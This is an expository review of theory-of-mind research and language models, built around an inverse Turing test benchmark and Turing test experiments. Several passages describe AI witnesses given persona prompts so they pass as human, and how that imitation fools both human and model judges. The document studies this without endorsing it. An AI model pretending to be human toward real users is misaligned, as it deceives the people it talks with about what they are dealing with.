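# Theory of mind in large language models, measured by telling human from AI conversation

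## Theory of mind, the Turing test and the reversal of roles

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can judge conversations as well as take part in them. In one such task, a model reads two chat transcripts. In each, a person asks a conversation partner questions. One partner is human and the other is an AI system, and the model has to say which partner is human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turned this task into a public benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which anyone can score a model.

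Telling human from AI conversation has been connected with theory of mind, the ability to ascribe mental states to others and use them to explain or predict behaviour, but the connection is not obvious. A model might pick the human because it has some idea of what a person would want, know or find irritating in a short chat with a stranger, or because people leave out apostrophes when they type. How much a good score reveals about social reasoning depends on which of these the model relies on, a problem that predates language models.

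### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) applied it to any creature that ascribes mental states to itself and to others, of its own or another species. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe a belief or an intention directly, and because anyone who infers one can use it to predict what others will do.

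Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, short films of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that she understood what the actor wanted and what he knew. But they conceded that this experiment alone could not rule out that she had recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it, or had picked what she would have done herself.

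Psychologists who work with children found a way to exclude at least one shortcut. If a character's belief is true, a child can predict what the character will do from the facts alone, so the character's belief has to be false. The best-known example is the story of Sally and Anne, which *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted from an earlier puppet play by Wimmer and Perner. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

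The right answer is the basket. To reach it, a child has to distinguish where the marble is from where Sally thinks it is, and then predict Sally's behaviour from a belief the child knows is false. A child who answers "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of the place where Sally will look. Leslie (2000) points out that the prediction also depends on Sally's desire. She goes to the basket because she wants the marble and believes it is there.

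Experimenters usually add a control question about where the object really is, because a child who gets it wrong may simply not have followed the story. In *Emotional understanding in Japanese children 3–6 years*, a July 2026 study, children earned the point only if they answered both questions correctly.

Three-year-olds consistently fail classic false-belief tasks, across hundreds of replications, according to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021). But the same paper reports that young children passed as often as older ones when the task did not require them to overcome the "curse of knowledge", the pull of what they themselves know. A similar dispute surrounds the 1985 study in which Baron-Cohen and his co-authors tested the idea that autistic children lack a theory of mind. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019) objects that many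 other children also fail false-belief tasks, including those with specific language impairment. So a child can fail for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds, much as Sarah could have succeeded for such reasons.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the usual modern version, known as the Turing test, the interrogator only has to tell a human from a machine.

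The witness (Turing's word) is the hidden human or AI to be identified. The interrogator questions a witness in live conversation, and the judge decides which witness is human. In Turing's game one person both questions and judges, but someone who only reads a transcript judges without asking anything. The models in Hager and colleagues' benchmark judge in this way.

In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he remarks shortly afterwards that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. By the same logic, a machine pretending to be a man should not be too quick or too accurate. In both cases, success depends on what the interrogator expects of people and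 of machines.

In one of the game's two forms, the two-party form, each conversation has a single witness. Turing described a version of it in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion, with a jury in place of the lone interrogator. The jury judges repeatedly, and sometimes the witness really is a man. Jones and Bergen (2024) used the two-party form with five-minute conversations in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Participants judged OpenAI's model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple fixed rules, 22% of the time. They judged actual humans to be human only 67% of the time.

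A verdict in the two-party form depends both on how human the witness seems and on how ready the interrogator is to say "human" at all. The three-party form removes most of the second effect because the interrogator talks to a human and a machine side by side, knows that there is exactly one of each, and has to say which is which. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party study

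The largest experiment of this kind appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as human witness. Interrogators saw their conversations with the human and the AI on a split screen. After at most five minutes, they said which one was human, how confident they were and why. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

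Four AI systems served as witnesses. The main models of interest were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with GPT-4o and ELIZA as baselines. Every language model received at least a minimal prompt, which stated that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. The prompt also included recent news and the instructions that human participants saw. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona prompt, an instruction to adopt the character and writing style of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

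The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI witness as the human.

| AI witness | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

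A machine passes the Turing test if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from a person. A pass is hard to establish, because interrogators guessing at random would also pick the machine 50% of the time. The study included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators picked it in fewer than a quarter of games, which suggests they were not just guessing. Both students and Prolific workers chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt significantly more often than the real person it was up against. Prolific workers also chose Llama with the persona prompt more often than the real person, but students chose the two about equally often.

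For the published version, Jones and Bergen added a replication with a fifteen-minute limit, 205 new participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%, although they now exchanged nearly three times as many messages.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Some cited only a gut feeling. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when interrogators based them on how directly a witness handled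 questions, or on a witness not knowing something that any AI should know.

Some of the votes for ELIZA came from the same kind of reasoning. One interrogator chose it as the human, commenting "I don't think AI would be so rude". This interrogator's idea of how AI behaves was fairly accurate for modern chatbots, but it led to the wrong answer about a program from the 1960s.

### What a pass shows

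Critics have long said that the test is too easy, because people readily see a mind in simple programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* replies that fooling an unsuspecting user is different from surviving interrogation, over many trials, by someone who knows that one of the witnesses is a machine. The persona-prompted models have now done the latter. Jones and Bergen still decline to call the result a direct measure of intelligence. They read the test as a measure of humanlikeness or, more strictly, of how well a witness fits the interrogator's own idea of how humans and AI systems behave. A machine can therefore score above 50% by matching people's expectations of a human more closely than a real human does.

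The role of the persona prompt is harder to assess. Turing would probably not have objected to it, since he said on the radio in 1952 that the machine is "permitted all sorts of tricks", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Jones and Bergen add that every AI system needs instructions. Yet the minimal prompt already stated the goal, and with it GPT-4.5 did not beat ELIZA by a statistically significant margin. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires. This second ability looks a lot like theory of mind, since it means predicting what another person will find convincing. The evidence is indirect, though, because a model with strong habits from its training as a polite assistant might fail in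 the same way even if it could predict the interrogator's reaction well.

There is also a dispute about whether five minutes is enough. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, argue that the limit rests on a misreading. Turing mentioned five minutes in a prediction, not as a rule of the game. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. The researchers therefore ran 37 games with no time limit, using GPT-4-Turbo. The games lasted about 14 minutes on average, and all but one of the interrogators identified the machine. As a benchmark, they also staged Turing's original contest between a man and a woman. Only 43% of interrogators were right in that contest, so the machine fell far short of the benchmark.

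The shorter time limit in five-minute tests probably explains little of the gap. Temtsin and colleagues found no effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right, and Jones and Bergen's models passed in fifteen-minute games, about as long as the average game without a time limit. The studies differed more in their witnesses than in their timing. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than those that passed, and its prompt called for formal language in answers of up to two sentences, nearly the opposite of how a slangy student would write. Neither study covers conversations of an hour or more, or interrogators with expert knowledge of AI, and either of these could change the result.

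### The machine as judge

In all these experiments a machine answers and a person decides. The person's verdicts depend on how the witness behaves and on the person's own ideas of what humans and machines are like. If the machine becomes the judge, the experiment tests its understanding of witnesses. To pick the human reliably, and by more than surface habits of typing, it would need some grasp of how people behave when a stranger questions them and how an AI system behaves when it pretends to be human. Stuart Watt proposed this reversal in 1996 as a test of "naive psychology", the everyday ability to recognise and ascribe mental states. Hager and colleagues have now run it on the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

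## How theory of mind in language models is usually tested

In most tests of theory of mind in language models, the model answers questions about a short story or dialogue rather than judging conversations. The questions are about what a character knows, believes or intends, a format that derives from the story of Sally and Anne. Researchers score the answers against a key, often with multiple-choice options, and can give the same questions to people.

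A model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, so in *FANTOM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) asked about the same fact in several ways.

### One fact, six questions

FANTOM consists of 256 conversations that a language model wrote and human annotators checked. In one of them, Kailey goes to get a coffee while Linda, David and Sally keep talking about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. When Kailey comes back, nobody tells her the breed. The model under test reads the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed, and answers six types of question.

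| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (free answer) | She does not know |
| The same question, with two options | "Does not know", not "golden retriever" |
| Who can say what breed the dog is? (list) | Linda, David, Sally |
| Can David say what breed it is? (yes or no, for each character) | Yes |
| Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? (list) | Linda, David, Sally |
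| Does Sally know this? (yes or no, for each character) | Yes |

All six questions depend on who was there when Linda mentioned the breed. A model that guesses between the two options in the second question will be right about half the time, but it has only a one in sixteen chance of guessing a yes/no question correctly for all four characters. A model that tends to say people don't know things would do even better on the two-option question, because Kailey doesn't know the breed, but it would go wrong on the lists by leaving out the three people who do. Kim and colleagues also made sure that the wrong answers about Kailey's belief shared more words with the conversation than the right ones, to catch models that only match words.

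A model's theory of mind is called "illusory" when it gets some of these questions right but fails others that need the same reasoning. GPT-4, the best general model at the time, scored about 90 out of 100 on the yes/no questions about who had the information. But even when told to think step by step, it answered a whole set correctly only 26.6% of the time. Computer science graduate students, who answered only the two-option and list questions, did so 87.5% of the time.

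### From Kosinski's claim to adversarial stories

The dispute over whether language models have theory of mind intensified in early 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested in a preprint that the ability might have emerged on its own as models learned language. GPT-3.5 had done about as well as nine-year-olds on his false-belief stories. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When completing a sentence about what Sam believes is inside, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability.

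Ullman (2023) changed the stories slightly in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a second story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 predicted that Mark himself would think the cat was still in the basket.

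Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a good average. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised the small ones rather than learned to multiply with 99% accuracy.

The published version of the study, Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a stricter test with 40 new tasks. Each task had a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to solve all eight to get credit for a task, so always giving the false-belief answer no longer worked. Two models from the GPT-3.5 generation solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

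The failures on Ullman's stories may not have been failures to understand minds. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container stories step by step. Models often went wrong because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that stating such implications outright removes many of the errors. A model that needs this help lacks some common sense about seeing, but it may still be able to work out what follows from a belief.

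People were also a less reliable standard than Ullman had assumed. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models also did poorly.

That was a side experiment in a larger comparison of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with a total of 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat the human participants on false beliefs, irony, hints and stories about things like lies and misdirection. It did worse only on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. GPT-4 was asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not give enough information.

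Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, and GPT-4 got every item right. They concluded that GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. LLaMA2-70B, by contrast, had beaten the human participants on the original faux pas test, where the speaker never knows, but its near-perfect score may have come from a bias toward answering "didn't know". When the researchers wrote new stories in which the speaker probably did know, its answers were no different from those it gave to neutral stories.

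Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated the hunt for weaknesses. Their program, ExploreToM, builds a story one action at a time, such as entering a room, moving an apple or telling someone a secret, and records what each character knows after every step. The correct answers therefore come from the program's own records and not from a language model. To decide which unfinished story *s* to continue, it looks for a low value of

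f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the share of questions about the story that the model under test answers correctly. The second term, h(s), is low if the story seems likely to meet other requirements, such as a certain number of characters. The search thus moves towards stories that the model gets wrong.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on one group of stories, in which objects moved between rooms, but reached 77% on another group built around private chats. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on its worst group. These figures show that the models had serious weaknesses, but not how often they would fail on ordinary stories, because the search selects for stories they fail on. Sclar and colleagues also found that the models had trouble keeping track of where things were, which is necessary for working out who knows where they are.

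### How recent models score

Two benchmarks from 2026 cover models released up to late 2025. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 types of task, most of them from psychology. The Llama 2 models from 2023 answered between 45% and 55% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. On the types of task that earlier benchmarks had used, average accuracy on most questions was close to 100%, so those tasks now do little to distinguish strong models from one another.

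The models were weakest on perception. Their median accuracy on tasks about what another person can see was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although human annotators agreed on the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but 62% on a task about the link between seeing something and knowing it, which children master earlier than hidden emotions. Models also had trouble with this link in the transparent-container tasks. Tong and colleagues suggest that the models have learned social patterns from text without the grounding in perception that children have.

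Some of the results may depend on how the team built and ran the test. The models had to answer with just a letter and could not reason in writing first. GPT-5.1 also generated much of the material, and the team revised or dropped questions on which its answers differed from the annotators'. That could have made the benchmark easier for GPT-5.1 than for other models.

In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between two uses of theory of mind. They used real dialogues in which one person counsels, supports or tries to persuade another. In the first task, the model reads part of a dialogue and picks the best of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the second, it is given only a profile of those six states and must pick which of four continuations fits. The table gives the range of scores across the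 three kinds of dialogue.

| Model | Identifying mental states | Choosing the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 95–98% | 18–29% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |

Guessing would give a score of 25% on the second task, so GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 must have favored the wrong options rather than guessed. GPT-4o had written those options to resemble the real continuation. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with passages from unrelated dialogues, GPT-5's scores rose to between 62% and 95%. GPT-5 could easily match a topic but had trouble choosing between plausible continuations on the same topic.

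Gemini 3 Pro is the exception. To check whether it had memorised the dialogues, Yadav and colleagues swapped the profiles for contradictory ones, so that "none of the above" became the right answer. Gemini chose it 80–95% of the time, which makes memorisation less likely. The result is weaker evidence of social reasoning, because Mistral 24B chose "none of the above" even more often, despite scoring below 8% on the original task.

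A professional counsellor correctly answered all 20 questions in a sample from the second task, and an expert co-author got 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Surprisingly, ordinary participants scored only 24–32% on the first task, even though most models did well on it. Yadav and colleagues attribute these low scores to lapses of concentration over long, specialised dialogues. Another possible explanation is that the answer options, which GPT-4o also wrote, suit the way language models describe mental states. However, the paid verifiers who checked these options agreed closely on the right answers.

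### Contamination and shortcuts

The tests are decades old and widely published, so they may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Kosinski wrote new stories for this reason. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new versions of the published tests, with the same logic but different content. GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the originals, which is good evidence that it was not relying on word-for-word memorisation.

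However, a reworded story can still have a familiar plot. GPT-3.5's mistake about Mark and the cat is what one would expect from a model that had learned that characters in such stories look in the wrong place. Ullman chose not to provide a program for generating variations, because developers could train models on its output until they passed, which would not show whether the models had acquired theory of mind. ExploreToM has since made such training possible. Sclar and colleagues used its stories to train a small Llama model, which then gained 27 percentage points on an older false-belief benchmark. They regard this as better reasoning about minds. A sceptic could attribute the gain to practice on similar stories, although the model also improved on ExploreToM stories more complex than those in its training.

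*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, recommends borrowing methods from research on animals and children. Researchers in those fields build a case gradually by ruling out simpler explanations, including associative learning. Kosinski's control stories excluded some simple rules, but Pang and colleagues think tests of language models should rule out more.

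One way to study how a model solves theory-of-mind tasks is to look inside it. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the representation was an outdated photograph, which involves nobody's perspective. So the model seems to solve false-belief stories partly with machinery that isn't specific to minds. This doesn't necessarily make its answers a trick, because a false belief is a representation that no longer fits the world. The study also doesn't establish whether the model has additional machinery specific to beliefs.

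Kosinski argues that if models pass the tests psychologists use on children, either the models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman replies that a test can be valid for children and still prove little about a machine, because people judge minds partly by what they know of the process behind a behaviour. For example, people don't feel rude ignoring a message that says "have a nice day" when they know it is a recording. Strachan and colleagues give a more specific reason. A child has to set aside their own view of where the marble is, but a model may have no competing view of its own, in which case the story does not pose the same challenge.

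### Predicting and adapting

In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) mainly object that a model could avoid every shortcut and still make no use of what it infers. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. Researchers can usually assume that a person who predicts another's move will act on the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues found that this did not hold for language models.

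Their simplest example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who makes the same move a hundred times in a row. If the opponent always plays rock, the model should soon play nothing but paper. Riemer and colleagues measured prediction as the percentage of moves the model foresaw, and adaptation as "regret", the difference between the points that the best strategy would have earned and the points the model did earn:

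regret = Σ (r* − r)

Here r* is the best strategy's reward in a round, r is the model's, and the sum runs over all rounds. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so the average regret per round is 0 for perfect play and 1 for random play.

Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves, yet its regret was 0.97 per round. Playing the best reply to its own predictions would have reduced that to about 0.05. Even when told the opponent's next move, Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24, while a basic learning program without that information had a regret of 0.08.

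One objection is that playing all three moves equally often is the equilibrium strategy, since no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this makes sense against an ideal opponent. But it misses easy wins against a predictable one, and an AI system that works with people will mostly meet partners who don't play ideally. The researchers also concede that prediction may be enough when a person only wants advice and makes the decision alone.

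This gap varies between language models. A later model trained to reason, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had a regret of only 0.07 against the repetitive opponent, even though it predicted just 64% of the moves when asked. It did badly, with a regret of 0.91, when the opponent responded to its moves. A model can be good at predicting an opponent's moves or at playing against them without being good at both, so a test of one ability is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

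Yadav and colleagues borrow the terms "literal" and "functional" for their two tasks, but choosing how a dialogue continues is still prediction in Riemer and colleagues' sense, because the model never has to respond to the person it is reading about. Some newer work does require models to act. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), for example, examines whether they can induce beliefs in others through planning and action.

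### Only human minds

The characters in all the stories and dialogues described here have human minds, or at least nothing suggests otherwise. The opponents in rock, paper, scissors are simple programs, but the model only has to predict and counter their moves, not work out whether it is playing a person or a program.

The right answers can depend on what kind of mind a character has. Kailey does not know the breed of Linda's dog because people do not hear conversations that happen while they are out getting coffee. If she were an AI system in a group chat, and her software gave her every message sent while she was away, she would know about the golden retriever and her name would belong on both lists. A model could get full marks on FANTOM without being able to work this out.

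## What it means to model the difference between human and AI speakers

People also differ from one another, though less than Kailey the person differs from Kailey the AI system. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* (Conway, Catmur and Bird, 2019) argues that the same situation produces different thoughts in different minds, so inferring what somebody thinks requires knowing something about their mind as well as the situation.

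### Minds as well as mental states

Conway and colleagues illustrate this with Sally and Anne. The usual answer is that Sally will look in the basket. But if Sally is very suspicious and expects Anne to steal from her, she may well look in Anne's box first. A child who knows this about Sally and answers "the box" has understood her better than one who gives the usual answer.

In the Mind-space framework, people represent other minds as points in a space with a dimension for each trait on which minds differ, such as suspiciousness, forgetfulness or intelligence. To infer someone's mental state, a person combines that person's position in the space with the situation, and relies more on whichever allows the more precise prediction. You hardly need to know someone's personality to infer what they feel when a bear is chasing them, but knowing how forgetful they are helps you infer whether they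 remember the chocolate they left in a cupboard last week.

On this view, a person who can represent beliefs may still ascribe the wrong one because they have misjudged the mind that holds it. Skill also depends on whose mind is being judged. Conway and colleagues cite evidence that typical adults infer the mental states of other typical adults more accurately than those of autistic people, and they doubt that it is meaningful to speak of someone's general theory of mind ability. By the same reasoning, a language model could be good at understanding people and bad at understanding AI systems, or the reverse.

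Hager and colleagues cite Conway and colleagues when they introduce the inverted Turing test, in which a machine is the judge. Conway and colleagues write about differences among people, so applying their paper to AI witnesses is an extension. Some of their dimensions, such as memory, carry over easily. Others may not, because a witness that has read a large part of the internet but has no bodily experience is hard to place on any scale designed for humans.

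### Four ways to use a reply

Suppose an interrogator asks what the witness had for lunch, and the witness writes "nothing lol, had class til 2 and now im starving". A judge could use this reply in several ways.

| Ability | What the judge might notice |
|---|---|
| Recognising style | There is a "lol", a missing apostrophe and no capital letter |
| Predicting replies | Students often answer like this, while a plain AI assistant would probably say that it doesn't eat |
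| Explaining replies | Hungry people mention their hunger without being asked, while an AI has no lunch to remember and would have to invent one |
| Allowing for imitation | An AI that is trying to pass as a student would also write this, because it is what the interrogator expects of a student |

Recognising style is not theory of mind. A program that counts missing apostrophes can do it without representing anything about the witness's mind.

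It is less clear whether predicting replies counts as theory of mind. Language models are trained to predict text, and one that has read thousands of student chats can produce a realistic student reply without considering what the student wants or knows. Prediction counts as theory of mind only if the judge arrives at it by considering mental states. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A system that recognises patterns may predict where something will move next, but it cannot explain why, and a theory of mind should do both. Cuzzolin's definition also includes understanding how a whole "class of agents" thinks, which is what a judge needs to know about humans and AI systems.

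Explaining replies does count, but philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have mental states at all, so a judge who explains a reply by the AI's aims might be ascribing something that does not exist. Ward (2025) avoids this problem in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* by treating a system as an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. "This witness is trying to sound like a student" is a useful description of an AI with a persona prompt, whether or not the AI has mental states.

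Allowing for imitation can be the most demanding of the four, because the judge may have to represent the witness's intention to make the interrogator believe something false. Ward lists intentions to cause false beliefs among the higher-order states that characterise theory of mind. But a judge could reach the same verdict through style recognition with better statistics, having learned from examples that AI witnesses overuse slang.

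To test whether someone explains another person's behaviour correctly, researchers need to know what that person really thought. *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds* describes the Interview Task, which provides this information. Participants watch recordings of mock job interviews and infer, for example, how the candidate would rate their own performance. The candidates and interviewers answered the same questions at the time, so researchers can compare each inference with what the person reported. The answer key for a Turing test transcript records only whether the witness was human or AI, which a judge can get right with a poor explanation or none.

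### Adding up the evidence

All four abilities can feed into one calculation. For each reply, the judge estimates how probable it would be if the witness were human and how probable if the witness were an AI. The difference between the logarithms of these two numbers is the log likelihood ratio, and the judge adds it up over all the witness's turns:

L = Σ [log P(reply | human) − log P(reply | AI)]

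Both probabilities are conditional on the question and everything said before it. A positive L favours a human, and a negative L favours an AI. If the judge began with even odds, the odds that the witness is human are now e^L to 1.

The interrogator's messages drop out of the sum because an interrogator who doesn't know who is answering is equally likely to ask a human or an AI a given question after the same conversation so far. The questions still matter as context, because "nothing lol" is a normal answer to a question about lunch but a strange one to a question about the capital of France.

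The formula leaves open where the probabilities come from. A style recogniser can get them by counting features in old transcripts. A judge with theory of mind would get them by way of mental states, which one could write like this:

P(reply | kind) = Σ P(reply | mental state) × P(mental state | situation, kind)

The sum runs over the mental states the witness might be in, and "kind" is either human or AI. The last factor, the probability of a mental state given the situation and the kind of mind, is a simple version of Conway and colleagues' proposal. This approach takes more work, but it should help with questions that no old transcript contains. Cuzzolin also expects theory of mind to be most useful in rare situations, but concedes that it is unclear how it could be if people learn their theories of other minds from observation.

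### A worked example with imitation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the judge considers only whether the witness uses slang and whether the witness mentions a local detail, such as the name of a campus café. For simplicity, suppose also that among human witnesses, those who use slang are no more or less likely to mention a local detail than those who don't, and that the same is true among AI witnesses.

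| | Human | Plain AI | AI with a persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slang | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a local detail | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A witness who is either a human or a plain AI uses slang and mentions the café. A human is three times as likely as a plain AI to use slang (0.6 ÷ 0.2) and 1.25 times as likely to mention the café (0.5 ÷ 0.4). With natural logarithms, L = 1.10 + 0.22 = 1.32, so even odds become 3.75 to 1, and the probability that the witness is human is about 79%.

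If a persona prompt makes the AI use slang 80% of the time, the slang becomes slight evidence against the speaker being human (0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75). The odds that the speaker is human fall to 0.94 to 1, a probability of about 48%. A judge who ignores the possibility of imitation would still estimate 79%.

A judge can make the opposite error when a witness mentions the café but uses no slang. Humans use no slang 40% of the time, plain AIs 80% and persona-prompted AIs only 20%. A judge who has plain AIs in mind would put the probability of a human at 38%, but the correct figure against a persona-prompted AI is 71%. The persona prompt reverses the cue, so a human who writes without slang looks like a machine to a judge who hasn't noticed the change.

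A judge usually does not know what instructions the AI received and has to average over the possibilities. If half of all AI witnesses had the persona prompt, the chance that an AI would use slang would be 50%, and a witness who uses slang and mentions the café would have a 60% chance of being human. To do this well, the judge needs a reasonable idea of how often and how well AI witnesses imitate people.

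This kind of mistake might partly explain why GPT-4.5 did so well with a persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's games. Persona prompts also lowered the accuracy of the best language-model judges in Hager and colleagues' benchmark.

### Choosing between two transcripts

Exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so the benchmark's task is a two-alternative forced choice. The odds that the human is in transcript A rather than B are e^(L(A) − L(B)), so the judge should pick the transcript with the higher L. No other rule can do better on average, because this one always picks the more probable arrangement.

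The accuracy of this rule equals the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which researchers use for judgments of single transcripts. Suppose a judge reads one transcript at a time and accepts the witness as human if L is above some threshold. If the judge lowers the threshold, they accept more of the humans but also more of the AIs. The ROC curve plots the share of humans accepted against the share of AIs accepted, for every possible threshold.

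With slang as the only cue and a plain AI as the alternative, the curve has three points. The judge can accept nobody as human, accept everyone who uses slang (60% of humans and 20% of AIs), or accept everybody. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.70. This matches the judge's accuracy at picking the human from a pair of one human and one AI. Only the human uses slang in 48% of pairs, only the AI does in 8%, and the judge has to guess in the other 44%. Half of those guesses are right, so the judge is correct in 48% + 22% = 70% of pairs.

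The area under the curve equals the chance that the human has the higher L in a random human-AI pair, with ties counting as half. If one AI transcript's L is the threshold, the share of human transcripts above it is the chance that a randomly chosen human has a higher L than that AI. Averaging this share over all the AI transcripts gives both the area and the chance for a random pair. In Hager and colleagues' benchmark, the area only approximates the chance that the human has the higher L, because one interrogator conducted both conversations in each pair and the pairs are therefore not quite random.

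If the AI has the persona prompt, a judge who still takes slang as a sign of a human is right in only 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The transcripts still contain useful information, because a judge who knows about the imitation would take slang as a sign of an AI and be right in 60% of pairs.

Pairs are also easier to judge than single transcripts. GPTZero, a commercial statistical detector, was right about 77.4% of individual witnesses in Hager and colleagues' data, but when they had it pick the transcript with the higher "human" score, it was right in 89.4% of pairs. Some of this improvement is expected. Suppose the scores of humans and AIs form two bell curves of equal width, with centres d' standard deviations apart (a distance called sensitivity). Accuracy is then Φ(d'/2) on single transcripts with the best threshold and Φ(d'/√2) on pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal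 distribution. An accuracy of 77.4% on single transcripts implies a d' of about 1.5 and an accuracy of about 86% on pairs. The rest of GPTZero's gain could come from a threshold that doesn't suit chat messages, since comparing two scores needs no threshold.

### Games against people and against AI

The example assumes that a judge has different expectations of humans and AI systems. Several experiments have looked for such expectations in language models by telling the models who they are interacting with.

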